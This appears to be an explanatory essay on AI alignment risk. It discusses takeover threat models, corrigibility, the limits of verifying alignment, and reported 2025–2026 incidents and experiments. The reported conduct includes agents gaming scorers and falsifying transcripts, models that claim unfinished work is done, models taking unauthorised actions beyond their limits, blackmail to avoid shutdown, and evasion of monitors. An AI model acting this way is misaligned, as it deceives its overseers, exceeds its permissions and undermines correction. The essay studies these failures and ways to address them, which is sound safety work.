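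Danger can also rise suddenly while ability improves steadily. In the example with six versions, the chance of a successful takeover rose by the same small amount each time, but the behaviour changed all at once. Small risks also add up over many steps. If each of twenty steps has an independent 2% chance of an undetected failure, the chance of at least one is 33%. If help from earlier generations cuts the risk per step to 0.5%, the total falls to about 10%.

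Yudkowsky's list leaves open how far small steps can go. It uses phrases such as "a dangerous level of intelligence" without giving a measurable threshold, so it is hard to test against current systems. Christiano's hope also depends on where that threshold lies, because it affects how much alignment work AI can do before a version appears that could win by deceiving its developers.

### Tests that are either dangerous or uninformative

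Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, that tests of capable agents that plan over long periods probably won't reveal when that version has arrived. They extend Cohen's earlier argument about reward to such planners in general, because an agent with almost any long-term goal may gain from deceiving people and escaping their control.

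A realistic test has to give the agent a real opportunity to take over, which is dangerous. If testers fake the opportunity to keep the test safe, a capable agent may notice. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, compares this to the way people behave at job interviews.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example could now succeed half the time if the opportunity were real, but believes with probability t that it is in a test where every attempt fails. An attempt is then worth 50(1 − t), compared with 10 for cooperating. The agent behaves well whenever t is above 80%, so its good behavior in a test it finds suspicious is almost no evidence about its goals.

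Developers could also use this to deter such an agent, by making real use look so much like a test that t stays above 80%. The agent would then cooperate in real use too. But it would have a strong reason to look for facts that the developers could not fake, and a more capable agent would be better at finding them.

Testing is more informative while systems are still bad at hiding things. If a current model considered deceiving its developers, its written reasoning might well show signs of this. That is a good reason to test now, although the evidence becomes weaker as models get better at hiding such signs. Bengio and colleagues do not think regulators should rely on testing. They propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

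### Designs that do not depend on weakness

Another approach is to avoid designs that are safe only because the system is weak. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) calls a design robust to scaling up if its safety does not depend on the AI staying below a certain strength. To check this, a designer can ask what would happen if the AI fully maximised whatever it is optimising. A common mistake is to restrict an AI so that the best remaining way to reach its goal has a side effect the designer likes. A stronger AI finds a way around the restriction and no longer produces the side effect.

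Garrabrant also worries about designs that are safe only when the AI is very strong. A system that acts on predictions of what people would approve might be safe if its predictions were perfect, but a weaker version's errors compound until it pursues something close to random. If one part of a system proposes plans and another checks them for flaws, safety may depend on the two being about equally capable, because a stronger proposer can find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

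In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky turns the first of these concerns into a rule. Designers should imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then cause a disaster, they should treat this as a bug, even if they are sure it will never have such power. Similarly, NASA's engineers would fix a program that made a rocket's engines explode when four planets lined up, however rarely that happens. An AI that relies on programmers to notice a jump in its abilities and press a pause button fails the test, because the jump might be too fast for them. Yudkowsky would have the AI detect the jump itself and pause until someone approved it. He accepts outside barriers, such as a cage that blocks radio signals, only as a second line of defence.

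Christiano considers this too demanding for a system with many parts, where one part might become all-knowing while the others do not. He thinks designers can often say fairly precisely how large a gap between the parts is safe. The counterproposal is that the system should measure the gap and stop if it grows too large.

The agent in the takeover example fails the omnipotence test because it would seize control if success were certain. The designers can see this only because the example specifies what the agent values. They can also apply the test to a reward function or an explicit plan for a system, but if premise 3 is true, they cannot apply it reliably to a trained network, because they don't know what the network would do with unlimited power.

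### Is a correctable agent an easier target?

Alignment researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Such an agent would not need perfect goals, because its owners could repair them. In point 23, Yudkowsky argues that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed planning in general. A robot that has to bring coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if staying on is not itself one of its goals.

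MIRI's researchers tried and failed to write a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself. The obvious approach is to make the agent value being shut down. If finishing its task is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 5, it will try to keep people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 15, it will try to get someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. If both are worth 10, it is indifferent, but then it has no reason to keep the button working and may let it break to save a little effort.

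Yudkowsky nevertheless considers corrigibility a less hopeless target than its main alternative, an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection and can safely act without their permission (point 24). Human values are too complicated to teach correctly on the first try. Corrigibility is simpler, but he thinks it goes against everything else the system learns. He compares teaching it to training a system that has learned arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 is 555. The exception might hold during training but would probably fail on unfamiliar problems.

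Current AI agents provide some evidence against him. When users change their instructions halfway through a task, the agents generally follow the new ones without resisting, even though they can understand the argument about coffee. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that these agents do not yet pursue goals consistently enough for the conflict to arise. Nayebi also claims a formal answer to MIRI's problem, with guarantees that cover multi-step decisions and agents that see only part of their environment. But these guarantees apply to an agent that already has the right objective, and developers would still need a way to train a network to have it, which is the difficulty in premise 3.

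### What can anyone prove about a system?

Developers could rely less on tests if they could prove a system was safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines what a fully general method for checking safety would have to do. Every program computes a function from inputs to outputs, which may be undefined for some inputs because the program never stops on them. An *alignment property* is a set P of functions that count as safe. It is *non-trivial* if it contains some functions but not all. A *universal alignment verifier* would take any program and decide whether its function belongs to P.

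A standard argument shows that no such verifier can exist. Given any program A and an input for it, we can write a program B that first runs A on that input, ignores the result, and then behaves safely. If A runs forever, B never answers. If never answering counts as unsafe, B is safe exactly when A stops, so we could use the verifier to determine whether any program stops on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. If never answering counts as safe, the same argument works with a program B that behaves unsafely after running A.

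This proof relies on programs that can run forever, but a simple feedforward network, which passes its input once through a fixed series of layers, always stops. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all of such a network's inputs is still NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Many networks are built from units that each either pass on a signal or output zero. With 300 such units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of these two states, and a checker may have to consider a large share of them. Großmann also cites a proof that checking simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer, the type of network behind language models, is even harder in the worst case.

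Observing a system can't generally replace a proof, because a single harmful output on an untested input is enough to make the system unsafe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a score of 99.9% is therefore less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Even if a system passes three million random tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is at most about one in a million, so a system that answers a billion requests a day could still fail a thousand times daily. The estimate also holds only if the tests resemble real use, and premise 4 is about the case where they don't.

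These theorems are among the worst-case results that Großmann relies on. No procedure can decide for every program whether it stops, but anyone can see that a program that counts to ten and quits will stop. The theorems rule out only a general procedure that could certify any system training might produce. They apply to weak programs as much as to strong ones, so they don't show that alignment fails as power grows. They matter for premise 4 because developers who lack a proof must rely on tests, and a misleading test does much more harm when the system is powerful.

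A proof about outputs would not be enough either, because whether an output harms anyone depends on what happens in the world afterwards. A proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI would therefore combine a verifier with a formal definition of safety and a mathematical model of the world. Großmann objects that its guarantees would hold only as far as the definition and the model were accurate. A strong agent that searches widely for unusual plans is also the most likely to find an error in the model.

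## What have systems trained with reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026 done?

The theorems cover every program that training might produce, but companies use only a few of these programs, and people can watch how those few behave. By 2026, developers were using RL to train language models as agents that work for hours or days on programming, research and computer security. These models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, which gives investigators some evidence about their motives as well as their actions.

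### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic and the safety organisation Redwood Research published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also changes in other ways. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, such as making a test program quit early so that it reports success. They then trained the model with RL on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew could be cheated in these ways.

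The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. It cooperated with malicious characters in test scenarios. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning involved pretending to be better aligned than it was. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

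The researchers then repeated the RL but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but it misbehaved in other ways 75–90% less often. The researchers' explanation is that cheating is associated with general dishonesty in human text, so a model that earns reward by cheating against its users' wishes becomes more like a dishonest character. Cheating has less of this effect when the model has permission, because it is only doing what it was told.

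The cheating came from a faulty reward, because the tests gave full marks to programs that didn't work. The effect of the added instruction is evidence for premise 3, that training on a reward does not determine what the agent wants. The models trained with and without the instruction had the same reward and both cheated, but they turned out very differently. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks that allowed them.

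### A test result that depends on cheating

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it can complete half the time. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

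METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheated. This gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but left so few long tasks that the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

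For example, suppose a model solves four of ten long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers leave out the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure is below half, so whether tasks of this length are within the model's time horizon depends on the scoring rule.

METR's tests illustrate premise 2. A copied answer can pass the same automatic checks as one obtained honestly, and METR could tell them apart only by looking at how Sol had obtained them. METR was measuring the model, not training it, so Sol already had a tendency to cheat before the tests, although METR thinks that the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI acknowledged instances of cheating in its safety document for the model, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding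 record* (Buntz, 2026).

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages during the test, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

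Each task in the ExploitGym test gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. Some tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks were 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

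The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find out how ExploitGym's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail them if they had not used the intended weakness. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, admits that one of the investigators had guessed that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

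Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their fellow agents. About 60 were mainly motivated by understanding the scorer, and about 30 by finding solutions or records. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check them carefully. The classifying agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

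The agents wrongly believed that the scorer looked at their transcripts as well as their answers, so they set out to falsify the transcripts. OpenAI was using its own version of the scorer, which checked only the flag, and the agents gained nothing from days of effort. Their attempt is still evidence about how well a stricter reward would work. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained false records of what a command had done. All the false records the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler cases.

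Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should carry on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Among the few exceptions, one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

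### How training rewarded this behaviour

Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how the agents came to behave like this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to look into such causes, including whether particular RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour. For now, the main evidence about the causes comes from OpenAI, which has the training records.

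In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the grader rewarded it. In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools could not set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time, and was rewarded for that too. Training reinforced this behavior, and OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding system became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model.

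These cases are clear evidence of faulty rewards. The graders checked only whether the result was right, but OpenAI also cared how the agent got it. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. But it also points out that users often want an intelligent agent to find clever shortcuts, which makes it hard to say which shortcuts count as cheating. This is the difficulty in premise 1, that a reward does not fully express what people want.

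OpenAI trains some agents to work together through an official tool. Other agents that lacked the tool occasionally found their own ways to exchange messages during training, which reinforced this behavior too. OpenAI believes the habit spread from the tasks where cooperation was allowed. If so, the agents applied behavior they had correctly learned in one setting to another where nobody wanted it, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right.

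### Work that looks finished

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Greenblatt published in April 2026, describes a less dramatic problem than the Hugging Face attack, one he met in his daily work. He calls it *apparent-success-seeking*, meaning that an AI tries to look as if it has done well, possibly at the expense of its other objectives.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them. The existing tests still passed because they were running the old code. The model then presented its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

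He repeatedly found that the models skipped the harder parts of large tasks, claimed to have finished, and mentioned problems only in passing, if at all. In one of his setups, a model could stop only after declaring that it had gone through a full checklist, and it sometimes declared this falsely. A second AI that reviewed the work caught some of the faults, but the first one's write-up often misled it. On some very hard tasks with no clear automatic check, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

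Greenblatt suspects that this comes from RL on tasks that are hard to grade. If a grader is more likely to notice a failed attempt at the difficult part of a task than to notice that the part is missing, a model earns more reward by leaving it out. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, and a success earns 1 while a visible failure earns 0. A polished report that skips the difficult part but fools the grader 60% of the time earns 0.6 on average, compared with 0.4 for the honest attempt. This is the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe, and an instance of premise 2.

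Greenblatt did not see the training records, so his account of the cause is a guess. He relies mostly on his own work with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though other people's impressions also influenced him. He gives models unusually long and difficult tasks and lets them work alone. He expects people who closely supervise an AI on ordinary programming to see much less of this behavior. In some cases he couldn't tell whether a model was misaligned or just not very good at the task.

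### Exceeding instructions

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking first.

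The new model was better in one respect, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It was less prone to stop before a task was complete, a fault OpenAI calls model laziness. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. This looks like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which an agent that pursues the rewarded qualities uses up those the reward leaves out. But OpenAI is still investigating why the new model got worse, so nobody outside the company can say whether a faulty reward was responsible. OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and give it more RL, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

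The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated security scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, though AISI gave it a smaller set of tests. In some runs, Astra carried on even after AISI told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside the limits and took it anyway, for instance because it thought the action was harmless.

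AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. An agent has less reason to hold back if it believes nobody can be hurt. Still, Astra was told to stay within the limits and did not.

### Faulty rewards or reward-seeking?

A model that cheats may want reward, or it may just have learned to do such tasks by cheating. The copied software library shows that training rewarded the wrong thing, but it is very weak evidence about what the agent wanted. The same is true of most of the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, which could come from a narrow habit of getting tests to pass.

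The Hugging Face agents are a better candidate for reward-seeking. OpenAI calls their behaviour metagaming, or reasoning about how training or testing works in order to maximise reward. Some had held a correct flag for days and kept going only because they thought the scorer would reject it. They were trying to satisfy the scorer and cared little about the task it was meant to measure.

But many of these agents helped others, which an agent that wanted only its own reward would have little reason to do. Some volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own attempts so that the rest could learn how the scorer worked. In some cases this was a small sacrifice, since an agent with an impossible task may have had almost no chance of passing anyway, and at least one agent gave this as its reason. Others helped even though they wrote that it would do nothing for their own task. Wijk and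 colleagues mention that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they helped.

Turner said a system would prove him wrong if it usually chose reward over its task and also tried to influence the reward signal. The Hugging Face agents did try to influence their scorer. But most of them had tasks they couldn't complete legitimately, so they never faced a choice between task and reward. The incident is therefore evidence against his prediction, but it isn't conclusive.

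Greenblatt thinks the apparent-success-seeking in the everyday cases resembles reward-seeking, with looking successful as the goal instead of reward. But he suspects that most of it comes from many separate habits that scored well in training (a kludge, in the terms of the behavioural selection model) and that the models are not deliberately sabotaging anything. Either way, the models did not end up with the aims their designers intended, which is all that premise 3 requires.

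### Signs of improvement

Developers have also had successes. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. OpenAI also ran its automatic review system on records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The essay *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it is not.

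A hundredfold reduction is large, but how much safety it provides depends on how often people use the model. If 10% of runs had led to a break-in, cutting that rate a hundredfold would leave 0.1%, or ten in every 10,000 runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test alone.

Greenblatt expects considerable progress too. In April 2026, he gave about a 70% chance that within a year the problems he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI. He gave about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone by then. Both forecasts assume tasks about as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist in work that even experts find hard to judge, including much of alignment research.

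Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI could help fix alignment failures. They chose ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, reward hacking and flattery. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small language model and built on each other's results for up to 48 hours. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not use the test questions or copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

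Chen and colleagues designed each method's score to be hard to game. For each of three to five tests, they calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed, then took the geometric mean of those shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 53%, but its geometric mean is zero. They also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

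For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they worked in nearly all cases when another AI probed the trained models in open-ended conversations. The team also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human proposal for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result.

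This is good evidence that developers can reduce a fault once they know how to measure it, even if each measure is an imperfect proxy. It is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has noticed or can measure. When the agents had only one test to optimise, their improvements did not carry over well, as premise 1 would suggest. The agents also had a score to maximise, and Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data that imitated the tests, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, as a company using such agents for research would have to do.

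The developers' own assessments are often favourable. In its safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released on almost every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt is sceptical, partly because Anthropic's descriptions of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also suggested much better behaviour than he found. He points out that companies work to improve the same measures they report, and may have commercial reasons to play down problems. When given impossible tasks and clear instructions not to cheat, Mythos Preview still cheated about 20% of the time, much like earlier models. Greenblatt nevertheless guesses that it behaves somewhat better than they did.

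### Would stronger systems be worse?

In AISI's tests, the rate of unauthorised attacks rose from 0% to 6.3% to 29.2% over three successive OpenAI models, as premise 4 would predict. But OpenAI also trained the models differently, so the increase may have little to do with ability. Greenblatt likewise saw more blatant cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but he had started giving his models harder tasks around the same time.

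People have so far been able to stop these systems, though sometimes slowly, so the debugging loop from the start of the argument still works. The first unauthorised message between agents appeared during training on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how important it was. On 20 July, about ten weeks after the first message, OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, then locked away the research model and stopped training it. Digital Trends reports that in September, after another agent got past its network restrictions, OpenAI halted that training run and paused similar work with its most capable models.

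The agents made this easier by hardly trying to hide from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden if they had focused on human investigators instead of the scorer. She judges that the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She also expects that within six months the best agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. These are her personal opinions, and her forecast is about what agents will be able to do. The July agents were mostly trying to pass a test, so they provide little evidence about whether future agents would try to run such an operation.

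METR found the overt misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring. OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and had told METR about it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR also judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

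By the same reasoning, METR could become more worried if future models appear to misbehave much less. Suppose that out of 100 models, 60 are sound, 30 misbehave openly and 10 have learned to hide it. One in seven of the 70 models that look sound is hiding something. If a later generation also has 60 sound models, but 20 misbehave openly and 20 hide it, open misbehaviour has fallen by a third, yet one in four of the models that look sound is hiding something. METR says that an ordinary test before release cannot establish whether a model has improved or only become better at evading the monitors, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

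## Does training on enormous amounts of human text change the conclusion?

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task. They could do so because a language model learns about permission, cheating and harm from human text before reinforcement learning begins.

Pretraining on human text is the basis of the strongest reply to the argument. The CoinRun agent started with no idea of a coin, so its aim had to come from rewards alone. A language model starts RL with concepts of honesty, safety and what people usually mean by a request. RL may then only have to select an existing concept, which should take much less information than building one.

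The reply also weakens Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution. Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it directly and could only favour drives such as sexual desire. Human values, by contrast, appear directly in the training data of AI systems.

The reply depends on pretraining creating a strong preference for the intended aim, and on few later rewards contradicting it. A simple calculation illustrates this, though real training doesn't calculate odds this way. Suppose the rewards for guarding a diamond fit two aims equally well, keeping the diamond safe and keeping a diamond in the camera image. These rewards don't change the odds between the aims, so if pretraining has made the first aim 99 times as likely as the second, it is still 99 times as likely after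 a million of them. But if the agent is then rewarded for faked images, and each such reward multiplies the odds of the second aim by ten, two of them make the second aim slightly more likely than the first, at odds of 100 to 99.

### Understanding values and caring about them

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers used to describe two difficulties: writing a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and getting an AI to care about the outcomes that function scores highly. Barnett thinks GPT-4 showed that the first is easier than MIRI had suggested.

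One of Barnett's examples is a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, because Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about. Barnett doesn't expect language models to fail dramatically at such a task, since they generally do what people mean.

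An AI could understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett argues that GPT-4 both understands them and gives reasonable answers when people ask it whether an outcome is good, so he thinks developers could use a later model's answers as the missing function. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the outcomes it approves of.

MIRI answers that the main difficulty was always getting an AI to care. Soares says he has long thought that most of the alignment problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and that choosing the target is a much smaller part. MIRI's 2017 research agenda made a similar point about people, who can understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without coming to disapprove of contraception. Barnett accepts the distinction but quotes Soares's 2016 statement that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human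 would be "no easy task", which suggests that MIRI expected trouble with both parts.

Soares also disputes that GPT-4 has solved the first part. He considers it common sense to call an ambulance for a woman in labour whose car has a flat tyre, and thinks the hard part is finding concepts that remain good targets when a system optimises for them very strongly. Barnett replies that Yudkowsky's early essays were about capturing ordinary human judgment, and that *AGI Ruin* requires only an AI that doesn't kill nearly everyone.

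Barnett's argument weakens premise 1. A model that can judge almost any described outcome leaves out far less of what people care about than a reward based on advertising revenue and clicks. But its judgments are still a proxy, and Gao and colleagues found that optimising a learned proxy too hard eventually makes the results worse. Premise 2 also still applies, because the model judges only a description of the outcome. If an agent hides a failed installation and describes it as a success, even a judge with perfect values will approve. MIRI's distinction between understanding human values and caring about them is premise 3.

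### Teaching a model how an AI should behave

If pretraining gives a model its starting preferences, developers may be able to improve them by changing the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models, varying only what the text contained about AI. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One used ordinary text, and another used text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs facing important decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

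The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do in situations involving deception, shutdown or power. Each question offered a good option and a bad one that would serve many possible goals. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
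|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples helped much more than removing text about AI, and the benefit extended to questions the examples did not cover. This supports Turner's worry that a model may act out what it has read about AIs, but it suggests that adding good examples may help. Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the examples only in the last tenth, or even the last hundredth, of this training.

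The difference remained after further training on example answers and on comparisons between answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that starting later training with good values might stop a model from forming a wrong goal early on and then faking good behaviour to protect it, but they did not test this.

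The experiments also did not test RL that rewards results a program can check, which is how developers now train agents. The questions measured what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose in a single step, and models this small cannot do long tasks on their own. After the later training, the model that had seen extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. This is hard to explain, but familiarity with bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove.

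Anthropic has tried something similar on much stronger models. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the character and values it wants its models to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on documents about this constitution could prevent blackmail. A year earlier, Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown.

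Training on scenarios very similar to the tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail close to zero. But in very different situations, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving admirably, cut misbehaviour in the test scenarios to less than a third, even though this material looked nothing like the tests. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, concludes that examples of good behaviour are often not enough and that explaining the reasons for it works better.

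To test whether the effect would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared several versions of a smaller Claude model with different starting data, then trained each with RL. The versions that began with better behaviour stayed ahead on all three of the team's measures throughout the run. This is direct evidence that a disposition learned from text can survive RL. However, the RL tasks were about avoiding harm, so the rewards favoured the same kind of behaviour as the constitution. The result doesn't show what would happen if the rewards favoured cheating. The problem also persists in current models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

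### When later training contradicts the text

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when later training conflicts with what a model has learned from documents. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow the Charter, a set of rules for sharing out the work fairly, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained some models on documents about AIs that follow the Charter, and others on documents about AIs that maximise profit.

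Each model then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the same crew satisfied both the Charter and the profit motive. The researchers tested the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, on voyages where the two motives favored different crews. The version trained on the Charter documents followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the version trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. In this case, the model's starting preference determined which motive it followed after training on examples that fit both, as the reply from pretraining predicts.

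The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The Charter version now followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the profit version chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The odds calculation suggests why so few examples could do this. The other 8,028 fitted both motives, so only the 164 gave a reason to prefer one over the other.

The two Charter versions were hard to tell apart in conversation. They showed similar knowledge of the rules and said about equally often that they preferred following rules to making a profit, although one now usually chose profit over the rules. This is a clear example of MIRI's distinction between understanding a value and acting on it. Baines and colleagues mention a similar result with a version of Claude Opus that researchers had deliberately trained to seek reward. It took destructive actions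 to get reward but looked the same as an ordinary version in conversation.

The documents also did less for rules that the later examples did not demonstrate. In another experiment, all the examples followed the Charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air learned those five fully. It followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had never seen the Charter documents. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when the documents described the two missing rules but gave no examples of an AI following them. This matters for premise 4 because developers cannot safely demonstrate good behaviour in every dangerous situation, so in some cases descriptions alone have to be enough.

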